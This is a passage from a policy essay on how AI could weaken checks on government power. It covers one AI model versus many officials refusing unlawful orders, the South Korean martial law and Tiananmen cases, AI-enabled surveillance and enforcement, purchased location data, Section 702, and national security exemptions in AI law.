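### A hundred officials and one model

Replacing many officials with one AI model can make an unlawful order much more likely to succeed, even if the model is as likely to refuse as each official was. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of all 100 officials in an office, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If one AI model with the same 5% chance of refusing does all the work, the order has a 95% chance of succeeding, because it depends on one decision instead of 100.

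Few real orders need everyone, though. The result changes a great deal if the order can survive some refusals, or if the ruler can replace the people who refuse:

| Who carries out the order | What stops it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 officials | One refusal | 0.6% |
| 100 officials | More than five refusals | 62% |
| 100 officials, with one replacement available for each | A refusal by both an official and the replacement | 78% |
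| 100 officials | More than ten refusals | 99% |
| One AI model | One refusal | 95% |

If the order can succeed despite ten refusals, the human staff are slightly more useful to the ruler than the model is. A mass programme such as cutting off benefits may well succeed despite them, because a few clerks who refused would protect only the families whose files they handle.

The assumption that officials decide independently is also doubtful. Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* for the idea that soldiers in a coup want to be on the winning side, so they watch what other soldiers do. Many may refuse if one general does, or all may comply if he stays silent. In the extreme case, where every official copies the first, the order succeeds 95% of the time, the same rate as with the model.

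The model's refusals may not be random either. If each rewording of a request has a separate 5% chance of being refused, a second attempt raises the ruler's chance of success to 99.75%. But if the model reliably refuses a certain kind of order, it blocks that order in every office at once. The calculation therefore supports the claim that replacing staff with AI removes an important check where a few people can stop an order, but a much weaker one where the ruler can work around them. It does not support the broader claim that AI is more obedient than people.

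### Seoul and Beijing

South Korea is the best recent example of staff not passing on a ruler's order. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and troops went to the National Assembly. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, said three days later that he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of the building. NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) reports that he told a lawmaker the order was "clearly illegal" and that he had not relayed it. He expected the people who carried it out to be held legally responsible, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter think an AI system would lack that motive for refusing.

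Accounts differ on who gave the order to drag out lawmakers. Kwak first attributed it to the defence minister, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Days later an army commander said it came from Yoon, as Reuters' *South Korea's Yoon gave orders to 'drag out' MPs during martial law* (2024) reports. Yoon denied this before the Constitutional Court, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025).

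A brigade commander also contradicted Kwak. He testified that Kwak phoned him at about one in the morning and said the president wanted the door broken down and the lawmakers dragged out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Kwak had good reason to present himself as someone who had resisted. If the brigade commander is right, the order got further down the chain of command before it failed.

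Other soldiers stalled. The Korea Times (2024) reports that troops sent to the National Election Commission thought their orders were illegal and spent time eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. They left without taking the commission's servers after the National Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law. An AI agent ordered to copy the servers' contents could have started at once and finished before the vote.

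The soldiers had help in defeating martial law. Citizens blocked them with their bare hands, and the soldiers' hesitation gave lawmakers time to gather and vote, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. The paratroopers had grown up with films and novels about the country's military dictatorship, so their reluctance was hardly independent, as the calculation requires it to be. The Constitutional Court later questioned 16 witnesses and unanimously removed Yoon, Korea Pro reports.

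Most of the soldiers ordered into Beijing against pro-democracy demonstrators in 1989 complied. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, which was to send 15,000 of them. On 18 May he told his superiors that he would not lead them, according to his trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). He argued that the protests needed a political solution and that soldiers could not tell "good people and bad people" apart in a crowd, and said that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

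Xu nevertheless telephoned the army's political commissar and passed on the order. At his court-martial, which Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates to 17 March 1990, he said in his defence that he had not obstructed his troops. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the commissar confirmed the call. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) recounts that the crackdown went ahead without Xu and became a massacre.

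Xu's refusal was at least as brave as Kwak's, but the leadership could find another commander. Refusal also gains time, but this helps only if somebody else can use it to act. South Korea's parliament met that night. When Xu suggested that China's National People's Congress might discuss the deployment, his superiors criticised him severely and made him pass on the order. If AI had replaced the soldiers, the outcome might have been much the same in Beijing but very different in Seoul, so the countries where refusal still works have the most to lose from such a change.

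### The case against bureaucratic friction

Some people would welcome a more obedient bureaucracy, because voters elect a president or governing party to change policy and unelected civil servants can delay those changes. Rozenshtein quotes the US Supreme Court's reasoning that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. He notes that, by this reasoning, an AI that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would maximize democratic accountability. He does not find the reasoning persuasive, but it is now influential at the Court.

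Officials who can stop an unlawful order can also stop a lawful one. If each of 100 officials has a 5% chance of obstructing a policy because they dislike it, a new housing benefit is as likely to be obstructed as a purge of political opponents. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter accept that a president who could carry out his agenda more effectively would bring significant benefits. AI might also make services faster and decisions less biased.

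Bernstein and Rodríguez reply that spreading power among officials is itself democratic. The administrators they interviewed responded to Congress, courts and the people their rules affected, as well as to the White House. Elections also put less pressure on a second-term president, who cannot run again. Some of what looks like obstruction is legal work. Agency lawyers often changed a policy to fit within the statute, which serves the legislature that passed it.

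This reply is convincing about lawyers and expert dissent, but it does not justify an official who quietly ignores a lawful instruction. Similarly, the law already protects civil servants who refuse to break the law, but not those who merely disagree with a policy. In principle, AI could improve on human staff by carrying out lawful policies promptly and refusing unlawful orders. But somebody would have to design it to do so, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is lawful. Human officials would then reach many different judgements, whereas copies of one model would probably all reach the same one.

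A more modest approach is to keep people in the positions where refusal matters most. Forethought's researchers suggest that junior officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted to use many of them would need the cooperation of human subordinates. More speculatively, they propose barring such weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that suppressing an uprising by force would require human soldiers. Neither rule would slow the work of civilian agencies such as a tax office or a housing ministry.

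## Surveillance and law enforcement when labour is cheap

Staff limit what a government can do because they can refuse unlawful orders and because they cost money. Police have always had to choose whom to watch, because watching people takes so many hours. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito observed that following a car constantly for four weeks would once have taken a large team of agents and several vehicles. Few investigations were important enough to justify that effort. Most people therefore had much privacy that no law had given them, and legislators wrote many privacy and criminal laws assuming this would continue.

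AI reduces the labour needed for much of the work of surveillance and law enforcement. Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis programme, now do work that used to take 2,000. The American financial industry's self-regulator uses algorithms to monitor 600 billion transactions a day. Police may save less labour than the military did with Maven, but even a tenfold reduction would let them look into many people whom they now ignore.

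### Lawful at every step

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, imagines an AI system that combines information the government has already collected lawfully. It draws on purchased data, the open internet, intelligence sources, footage from public security cameras, and what people have told agencies, for example in mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for further information and decides whether to recommend prosecution.

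Suppose a woman states in a mortgage application that she will live in the house she is buying, which gets her a better interest rate. The system might then build a case against her as follows:

1. A federal housing agency already has her application.
2. Another agency buys location records from a data broker, which show that her phone spends every night in a different city.
3. A public website advertises the house for rent.
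4. The system compares these records, flags a possible false statement and drafts a warrant application for her bank records.
5. A judge finds probable cause and signs the warrant.
6. The system recommends that prosecutors charge her.

A detective could have done all of this, but would probably not have spent a week on it without a reason to suspect her. The system can make the same comparison for every mortgage in the country, which gives the state a power it did not have before.

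American law mostly restricts which pieces of information officials may obtain, and places fewer limits on combining them. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies share people's records, but it has broad exceptions, including one for law enforcement. The warrant requirement in step 5 is a real check on whether there is enough evidence against this woman, but the application does not show the judge why the system first looked at her or how many other applications it drafted that day.

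O'Keefe expects such a system to find thousands of unnoticed crimes, which could be valuable. He worries about whom a government would choose to investigate, and proposes requiring Congress to approve these systems before agencies use them. Suppliers can also object to such uses, as Anthropic did when it refused to permit mass surveillance with its models.

### Proving selective use

O'Keefe mainly fears that a malicious government would scrutinise its opponents and ignore its allies. American courts recognise a defence of selective prosecution, but it rarely succeeds. Defendants generally have to show that prosecutors singled them out for a forbidden reason, such as race or political belief, and did not charge similar people.

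Cheap investigation would make biased enforcement even harder to prove. Suppose one adult in 20 has committed an offence that an AI system can detect. An official who runs the system on 2,000 opposition donors, but never on his own party's donors, will get about 100 good cases, all against the opposition's donors. All the defendants are guilty, and each knows only about her own case. To prove the bias, a defendant would need to find out whose records the official had searched, and then show that a search of his party's donors would have found similar offences.

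The official could also target opponents without searching for them by name. He might start with a city that votes for the other party, or an offence common among that party's supporters, and give an ordinary reason for either choice.

On the other hand, software can record every search. A complete log might make political bias easier to prove than it is today, when a prosecutor's private motives usually leave no record. But the agency would have to keep the log, and someone outside the agency would have to be able to read it.

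### Purchased location data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police often need a warrant from a judge to search lawfully. From the 1970s, the Supreme Court generally held that this protection did not cover records people had handed to a third party, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception by requiring the government to get a warrant for seven days or more of location records from a phone company.

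Agencies could still buy similar location records. Apps and advertising networks collect phones' locations, and brokers sell the data. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) says that news reports in 2020 revealed that several agencies had bought such data for law enforcement. It was unclear whether *Carpenter* applied to these purchases, because the Fourth Amendment does not regulate purchases on the open market.

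The Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, but did not settle that question. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google identify phones near the building at the time. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that Google eventually gave police three names and about two hours of location data on Okello Chatrie. The justices held by six votes to three that obtaining the data was a search. They reasoned that even short-term monitoring can reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations.

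Two privacy advocates, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that the ruling should also cover data the government buys. The Court said that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. In their view, someone who installs a flashlight app no more intends to inform the police than someone who uses Google's maps, so it should not matter whether the government paid for the data.

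That is a good argument about what phone users expect, but the government can reply that the majority described police as intruding on privacy when they "demand the information", whereas a broker sells it willingly. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also argues that buying data raises no Fourth Amendment concern if the data is tied to an advertising identifier instead of a phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this spurious because others can work out who is behind the identifier. They still doubt that courts will settle the matter soon. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so few people know they have something to challenge, and the Court ruled on the warrant in *Chatrie* seven years after it was issued.

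The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026). Customs and Border Protection has used data from brokers to detect the movement of undocumented immigrants, according to the Texas Law Review article *The Clocks Are Striking Thirteen*. The intelligence agencies published their first report on commercial data purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

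In the best-documented recent case, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, bought access to Webloc, a tool that finds the phones present in a chosen area at a chosen time. ATF's director told a House hearing in May 2026 that the agency had not used it in a criminal case because it had no policies for doing so. Biometric Update's *ATF drops AdTech surveillance tool as ICE eyes commercial location data* reports that the director gave congressional staff a different account in June. ATF had run 341 searches, of which 222 were tied to active case numbers, 64 related to violent crime and 55 were for training and demonstrations.

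None of these searches had a warrant. Two members of Congress said in a statement that a prosecutor and a judge both raised concerns in an arson case, and ATF had to get a court order for phone-tower records instead (Associated Press, *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns*, 2026). The agency then cancelled the contract, saying the tool did not meet its needs.

The Webloc case is evidence of how easily an agency can obtain the data that an AI system for picking suspects would need. Published descriptions of Webloc show a searchable database, with no sign of such a system, and 341 searches are far from mass surveillance. The case also shows that questions from two legislators can stop a purchase once they know about it, though they stopped it at only one agency. ICE, the US military and some local police forces also use Webloc, according to Associated Press.

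### Section 702

The intelligence sources in O'Keefe's example could include messages collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702, added in 2008, lets agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are classified, approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time but does not review each target. Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

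When Americans write to a target, the government collects their messages too. The FBI can then search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant. Defenders of the practice argue that the government obtained the messages lawfully, so reading them is not a new search. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the practice to a tax fraud investigation, in which the FBI does not need a warrant to get the suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The surveillance court has accepted the defenders' argument four times.

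A federal district court disagreed in February 2025, holding in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government generally needs a warrant each time it searches for an American in this data. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case is on appeal.

This disagreement matters well beyond foreign intelligence. If reading lawfully held data is never a new search, the Fourth Amendment barely limits a system that combines all the data the government holds. But combining the data might itself require a warrant if some searches of the government's own files do. *Hasbajrami* does not go that far, since it is about intercepted private messages, which are more sensitive than a mortgage application.

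FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. In 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. The fall suggests that requiring internal approval can greatly reduce searches, even when no judge is involved.

The count may be incomplete, though. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, describes an undisclosed ruling that the press reported earlier in 2026. The surveillance court reportedly criticised agencies for using filter tools that searched for Americans without logging the searches. Neither auditors nor a defendant who suspected a political motive could check an unlogged search. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key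 Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen advocacy groups say that officials have misused Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. They add that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they run out. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the surveillance court approved a year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

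Congress has not agreed on a replacement. In April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In November, supporters were trying to attach a renewal to a larger bill before the new Congress arrived. Opponents wanted a separate vote on requiring a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans.

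If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target after March. Every application needs the attorney general's approval and a sworn statement of why the target is a foreign power or its agent. At the 2025 number of targets, that would be more than 950 applications a day. Requiring individual orders therefore limits surveillance partly because each one takes work. If AI could draft the applications, the judges' time would become the main limit, and they would be under pressure to approve applications quickly.

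### Facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied how cheap surveillance affects political opposition in China. They matched local governments' contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of protests and other unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

When the weather favoured protest, unrest increased less in places whose police had already bought more facial recognition. The economists used the weather because it affects whether people protest but has little to do with police budgets. A simple comparison of cities would not show this effect, because a tense city might have both more protests and more cameras. The companies that won the contracts also later produced more new software, for both commercial customers and the government, and became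 more likely to export.

This is decent evidence that the technology helped local governments control dissent, but the mechanism is unclear. Police may have arrested organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected cameras to identify them. The unrest records come from news coverage, so some of the decline could reflect less reporting. The contracts show what a government bought, which is only a rough guide to how it used the technology.

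The result may not hold in countries where courts can exclude evidence and newspapers can report on police purchases. But it does show that surveillance can weaken opposition without many prosecutions, by deterring people from attending protests, which leaves them with no criminal charge to contest.

### Perfect enforcement

Rozenshtein uses "perfect enforcement" to mean automated enforcement that catches nearly every violation. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, so officials have always had to choose which violations to pursue. The Supreme Court has held that judges should generally not review decisions not to enforce the law, because agencies have to ration their resources. This discretion lets officials show mercy and consider the circumstances of a case.

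He asks what would happen if the president ordered the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that identified everyone who had overstayed a visa and issued enforcement actions against all of them, which ICE officers would carry out. The Constitution requires the president to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. A president could argue that this clause permits full enforcement, or even requires it, now that a shortage of staff is no longer an excuse.

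Full enforcement would also make existing penalties harsher. Legislators often set a high penalty because they expect officials to catch few offenders and overlook minor cases. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one offence in 100. A driver who speeds 50 times a year then pays an average of $100 a year, or $2 per offence. If cameras catch every offence, the same driver owes $10,000. The burden would rise without a vote by the legislature, which would have to cut the fine to $2 to restore the old level.

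In practice, most drivers would slow down long before they owed $10,000, and there would be fewer accidents. Adapting is harder for people who cannot undo the violation or did not know about the rule. Someone who has already overstayed a visa, for example, cannot avoid the penalty by changing their behaviour.

Perfect enforcement is also further off than perfect detection, because somebody still has to arrest people, hear their cases and detain them. Software can find more cases than an agency can pursue, as with the IRS model that may be shelved for lack of auditors. If a system flags a million visa overstays and officers can pursue only 50,000, officials have far more choice over whom to pursue than before. They could choose the most dangerous people or those who had criticised the government. The presumption against reviewing decisions not to enforce would make it hard to challenge their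 decision to leave the others alone.

Rozenshtein's and O'Keefe's fears therefore partly conflict. A government that enforced a law against everyone could not use it selectively against its opponents. The danger of selective use is greatest when detecting violations is cheap but following up on them is still expensive, which is the more likely situation in the next few years.

### The case for cheaper enforcement

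More capable policing has obvious benefits. Detectives in the *Chatrie* case did not know who had robbed the credit union until they got three names from location data, and Chatrie pleaded guilty. Cheaper investigations would also help victims of fraud, burglary and other crimes that police rarely have time to investigate.

Discretion also lets officers discriminate. An officer who can let one driver off with a warning can fine the next for the same offence because of his race. Rozenshtein acknowledges that software might treat identical violations identically and make fewer mistakes than people, and that the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process might then favour using it.

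He presents this as a possibility and does not measure it. Much would depend on which records the system could search. People who claim benefits or apply for visas must give the government a lot of information, while a wealthy tax evader may leave few records outside his accountant's office. A system that treated every record identically could still find far more offences among the poor.

Small error rates also matter more when the system checks everyone. Suppose it examines a million people, 1% of whom have broken a rule, and is right about 99% of the guilty and 99% of the innocent. It will flag 9,900 guilty people and 9,900 innocent ones. A detective who uses the same software only on people she already suspects can make far fewer false accusations, because a larger share of the people she checks are guilty.

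The argument that AI makes enforcement more consistent is strongest when an agency limits officials' freedom to choose which flagged people to pursue. The agency could pursue the most serious cases first under a published rule, choose the rest at random, and let an outside auditor compare the search log with the cases it brought. Officials who objected to human bias should find these limits easy to accept. Without limits like these, the software would make detection more consistent, but the same people as before would decide whom to prosecute.

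## National security exemptions and secrecy

An outside auditor can compare an agency's searches with its prosecutions only if the law gives the auditor access to both. AI laws rarely give anyone such access to intelligence agencies or armed forces, because most contain a national security exemption, a clause that excludes military, intelligence or security uses. The scope of these exemptions depends heavily on their wording.

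### Three exemptions compared

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption depends on what the system is used for, not who uses it, so a private company that analyses intercepted messages for a spy agency is also exempt. Because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, the Act still applies to police use of a system that intelligence officers also use.

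*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act justifies the Act's national security exemption partly on the basis that the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states. It also treats public international law as the better framework for regulating lethal force. However, Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. In one of those earlier cases, decided in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when a government made phone companies hand data to its intelligence agencies.

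The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024. A state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", according to the clause that SecurityWeek quotes. This wording is much looser than the EU's "exclusively for". A police database that occasionally helps to catch spies would not qualify for the EU's exemption but might qualify for the treaty's.

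Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the treaty's national security clause a blanket exemption. That is nearly right, although EU Monitor notes that exempt activities must still be consistent with international human rights law. This condition adds little, since states already had to obey that law. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says the treaty is intended only to help put existing human rights into practice, not to create new ones. A state that relies on the exemption keeps its existing human rights duties but avoids the treaty's additional ones, such as providing remedies for people harmed by AI.

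The American exemption depends on the type of computer system. OMB's memorandum on agencies' use of AI does not cover national security systems, which a federal statute defines as those used for intelligence, codebreaking, military command, weapons or handling classified information. Some routine administrative systems, such as payroll, do not count.

In October 2024, President Biden set separate AI rules for national security systems through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a framework published alongside it banned some uses, identified others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks. One ban covered tracking people solely because they had exercised their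 constitutional rights.

None of this remains in force as presidential policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Agencies may still have internal rules written under the old memorandum, but they must revise them to fit the new one.

The replacement rules for national security systems were due by 3 September 2026, but the White House does not appear to have published them. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems are responsible for writing them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, and its other members come from the Pentagon, OMB, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the office of the director of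 national intelligence. The executive is therefore writing rules for itself. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

Until then, the main limit is the memorandum's own ban on using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what was already unlawful, and the executive can authorise much of the rest. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court.

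Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are less critical than EPIC. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change because both memorandums hold human commanders responsible for how they use AI. He is right about that principle, but the new memorandum drops the earlier one's specific bans. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the new memorandum does not settle who decides which surveillance is lawful, and she wants Congress to settle that question.

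### The double black box

Even good rules are of little use if nobody outside an agency can tell whether it follows them. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes hard-to-interpret AI inside a secret government programme. Deeks argues that overseers then face two problems. Secrecy already makes it hard for them to learn what an agency has decided. With AI, the officials who made the decision may not fully understand it themselves, as Deeks adds in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*.

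Suppose an intelligence agency buys a system that scores phones in a foreign port by how likely their owners are to be smuggling weapons.

A legislative committee can question the agency's director in private and withhold funding. Its members might learn that the system exists, what it costs and how accurate the agency believes it is. They could not easily check the accuracy, because the agency would choose the test cases and run the test. They also could not show the results to an outside statistician who had no security clearance. Legislators lack the executive's expertise and often depend on the executive for information, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*.

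A court would probably see little of a government's secret use of AI, because somebody has to sue first. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages or was about to. Plaintiffs who can show this may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reads classified documents, but usually hears only from the government.

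Internal inspectors, such as an inspector general's staff, would see the most. They could read the contract and the search logs, interview analysts and discover, for example, that the analysts took no more than ten seconds to approve each phone the system flagged. They might still be unable to find out why the system had flagged a particular phone. The executive can also restrict inspectors general. The defence secretary may stop an audit to protect certain military and intelligence secrets, but must give Congress the reasons.

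Rozenshtein thinks that secrecy and opaque AI together make Congress's checks ineffective. According to a review in Lawfare, Deeks makes the more cautious claim that overseers will find their job increasingly hard. Deeks's claim is more convincing, because an overseer can test a system without understanding how it works. For example, the overseer could run it on phones whose owners the agency had already identified and count the mistakes. The main obstacle is secrecy, which a legislature can reduce. The opacity of AI matters more in individual cases, when someone wants to know why the system picked them, because a human analyst could at least answer questions about the choice.

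### Emergency powers and deference

The executive has wide freedom to decide what counts as national security, especially in an emergency. American presidents claim some emergency powers directly from the Constitution and get others from statutes. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect. He imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack the power grid. The president responds by ordering AI monitoring of all network traffic and automated screening of financial transactions, and the monitoring continues after the 48-hour attack ends.

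A declaration of emergency could indirectly exempt an AI system from OMB's memorandum. It would give the president a reason to treat the screening of domestic payments as national defence and to run the screening software on a classified network. The software would then count as a national security system, so OMB's testing requirements would no longer apply and agencies could leave it out of the public inventory.

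Courts could object, but Rozenshtein argues that they usually defer to presidents in emergencies. The Supreme Court upheld the internment of Japanese Americans in 1944, a decision it has since disowned, and the first Trump administration's travel ban in 2018. The best-known exceptions include its refusal to let Harry Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War, and its rulings after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that let detainees challenge their imprisonment. The steel companies and the detainees knew what the government had done to them, but people whom a secret system has rated as high risk usually do not know about the rating.

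### From foreign intelligence to domestic police

Suppose the agency now lends its phone-scoring system to police at home, who want to find drug dealers. Different rules apply before and after the loan:

| Rules | While only the intelligence agency uses it | After the police borrow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt | The Act applies to the police use |
| Council of Europe treaty | The state may exempt it | The treaty applies, unless the state ties the police work to national security |
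| US federal police | The June 2026 memorandum and any classified rules | OMB's memorandum applies, unless the software stays on a national security system |
| US city police | The June 2026 memorandum and any classified rules | State and local law apply, but OMB's memorandum does not |

The EU has the clearest rule on national security systems that are put to other uses. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a system lent to the police for law enforcement, even temporarily, falls within the Act, and the police force must make sure that it complies with the duties on civilian public bodies. A recital only helps to interpret a law, but Article 2(3) supports the same result because it exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Conversely, a police system becomes exempt when an intelligence agency uses it for national security.

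The police may have trouble complying with the EU AI Act if an AI system's test results are classified. They may also dispute that the Act applies. It counts preventing threats to public security as law enforcement, but Verfassungsblog points out that public security is hard to distinguish from national security. A counterterrorism unit looking for a bomber could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

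American law has a bigger gap. If federal police run the software on their own ordinary network, OMB's memorandum should apply, and using the scores to choose suspects would probably count as high-impact. But the intelligence agency could keep the software and send the police a list of names. The software would still be on a national security system, so its tests could stay secret while police acted on its results.

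The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad, so a national security agency may have designed an AI system to work without warrants. The Constitution still applies to police who use that system. They could be breaking the law if they used it in the same way on people in the United States, but a suspect might never learn where the lead came from.

A department's own AI rules can cover both national security and law enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, revised in September 2026, applies to its intelligence offices and national security systems as well as its law enforcement. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the directive forbids arrests, searches and seizures based solely on AI output. The ban would apply to immigration officers who used software borrowed from the department's intelligence office.

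However, the revision lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans, where law and government-wide policy allow. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the officer has to document the reasons but does not have to notify Congress or the public, and that waivers never expire. Bowman also worries that one part of the department will use a model that reviewers approved for a different mission. The White House memorandum encourages similar sharing by ordering national security agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models.

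### The case for exemptions

Supporters of exemptions argue that disclosure would reveal methods. If smugglers learned that a system looked for phones that went silent near the docks, they would leave their phones on. This is a good reason to hide targets, data sources and the signals a system relies on, but a poor reason to hide what agencies may not do. A foreign spy would learn nothing useful from a ban on tracking protesters, for example. The Biden administration published its list of banned uses.

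A second argument is that some operations are too fast for prior approval. A system that defends a military network may have to respond to an attack in milliseconds, so no judge could approve each response. But officials could still test the system before using it and review its actions afterwards. Speed is also a weak argument for exempting surveillance programmes, which may run for years.

Adversaries without similar limits are a more serious concern. The June 2026 memorandum states that America's competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. If safety paperwork delayed a useful defence by a year, soldiers could die. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims that Biden's memorandum burdened the adoption of AI, but neither the fact sheet nor the June 2026 memorandum names a system that Biden's memorandum delayed. The fact sheet also says that the Pentagon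 had agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks by May 2026, before Trump replaced the old rules. Competition with foreign armies also does not explain why an agency should have fewer limits when it watches its own country's citizens.

### Oversight without full disclosure

Legislators could oversee secret AI without publishing everything about it. They could hire technical staff with security clearances, require agencies to give them classified inventories of AI uses, and set dates for disclosure. Experience with other secret programmes suggests each of these would help, but overseers with clearances can still miss a great deal.

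From 2006, for example, the surveillance court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on condition that it searched only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. But an automated alert system compared new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that condition. The court did not know this until the Justice Department reported it in January 2009. The NSA explained that no single person there had fully understood the system's technical design. The system broke the court's rules for more than two years, even though it was much simpler than modern AI.

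In response to the report, the court made the agency get approval for individual searches for several months. But the public learned of the programme only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified information, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court found the collection unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it soon afterwards. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum.

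Legislative staff with security clearances can investigate secret programmes thoroughly if they get the documents. Staff of the Senate intelligence committee reviewed more than six million pages about the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, and concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information. The committee published a summary in December 2014, nearly six years after the programme ended. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched computers the staff were using.

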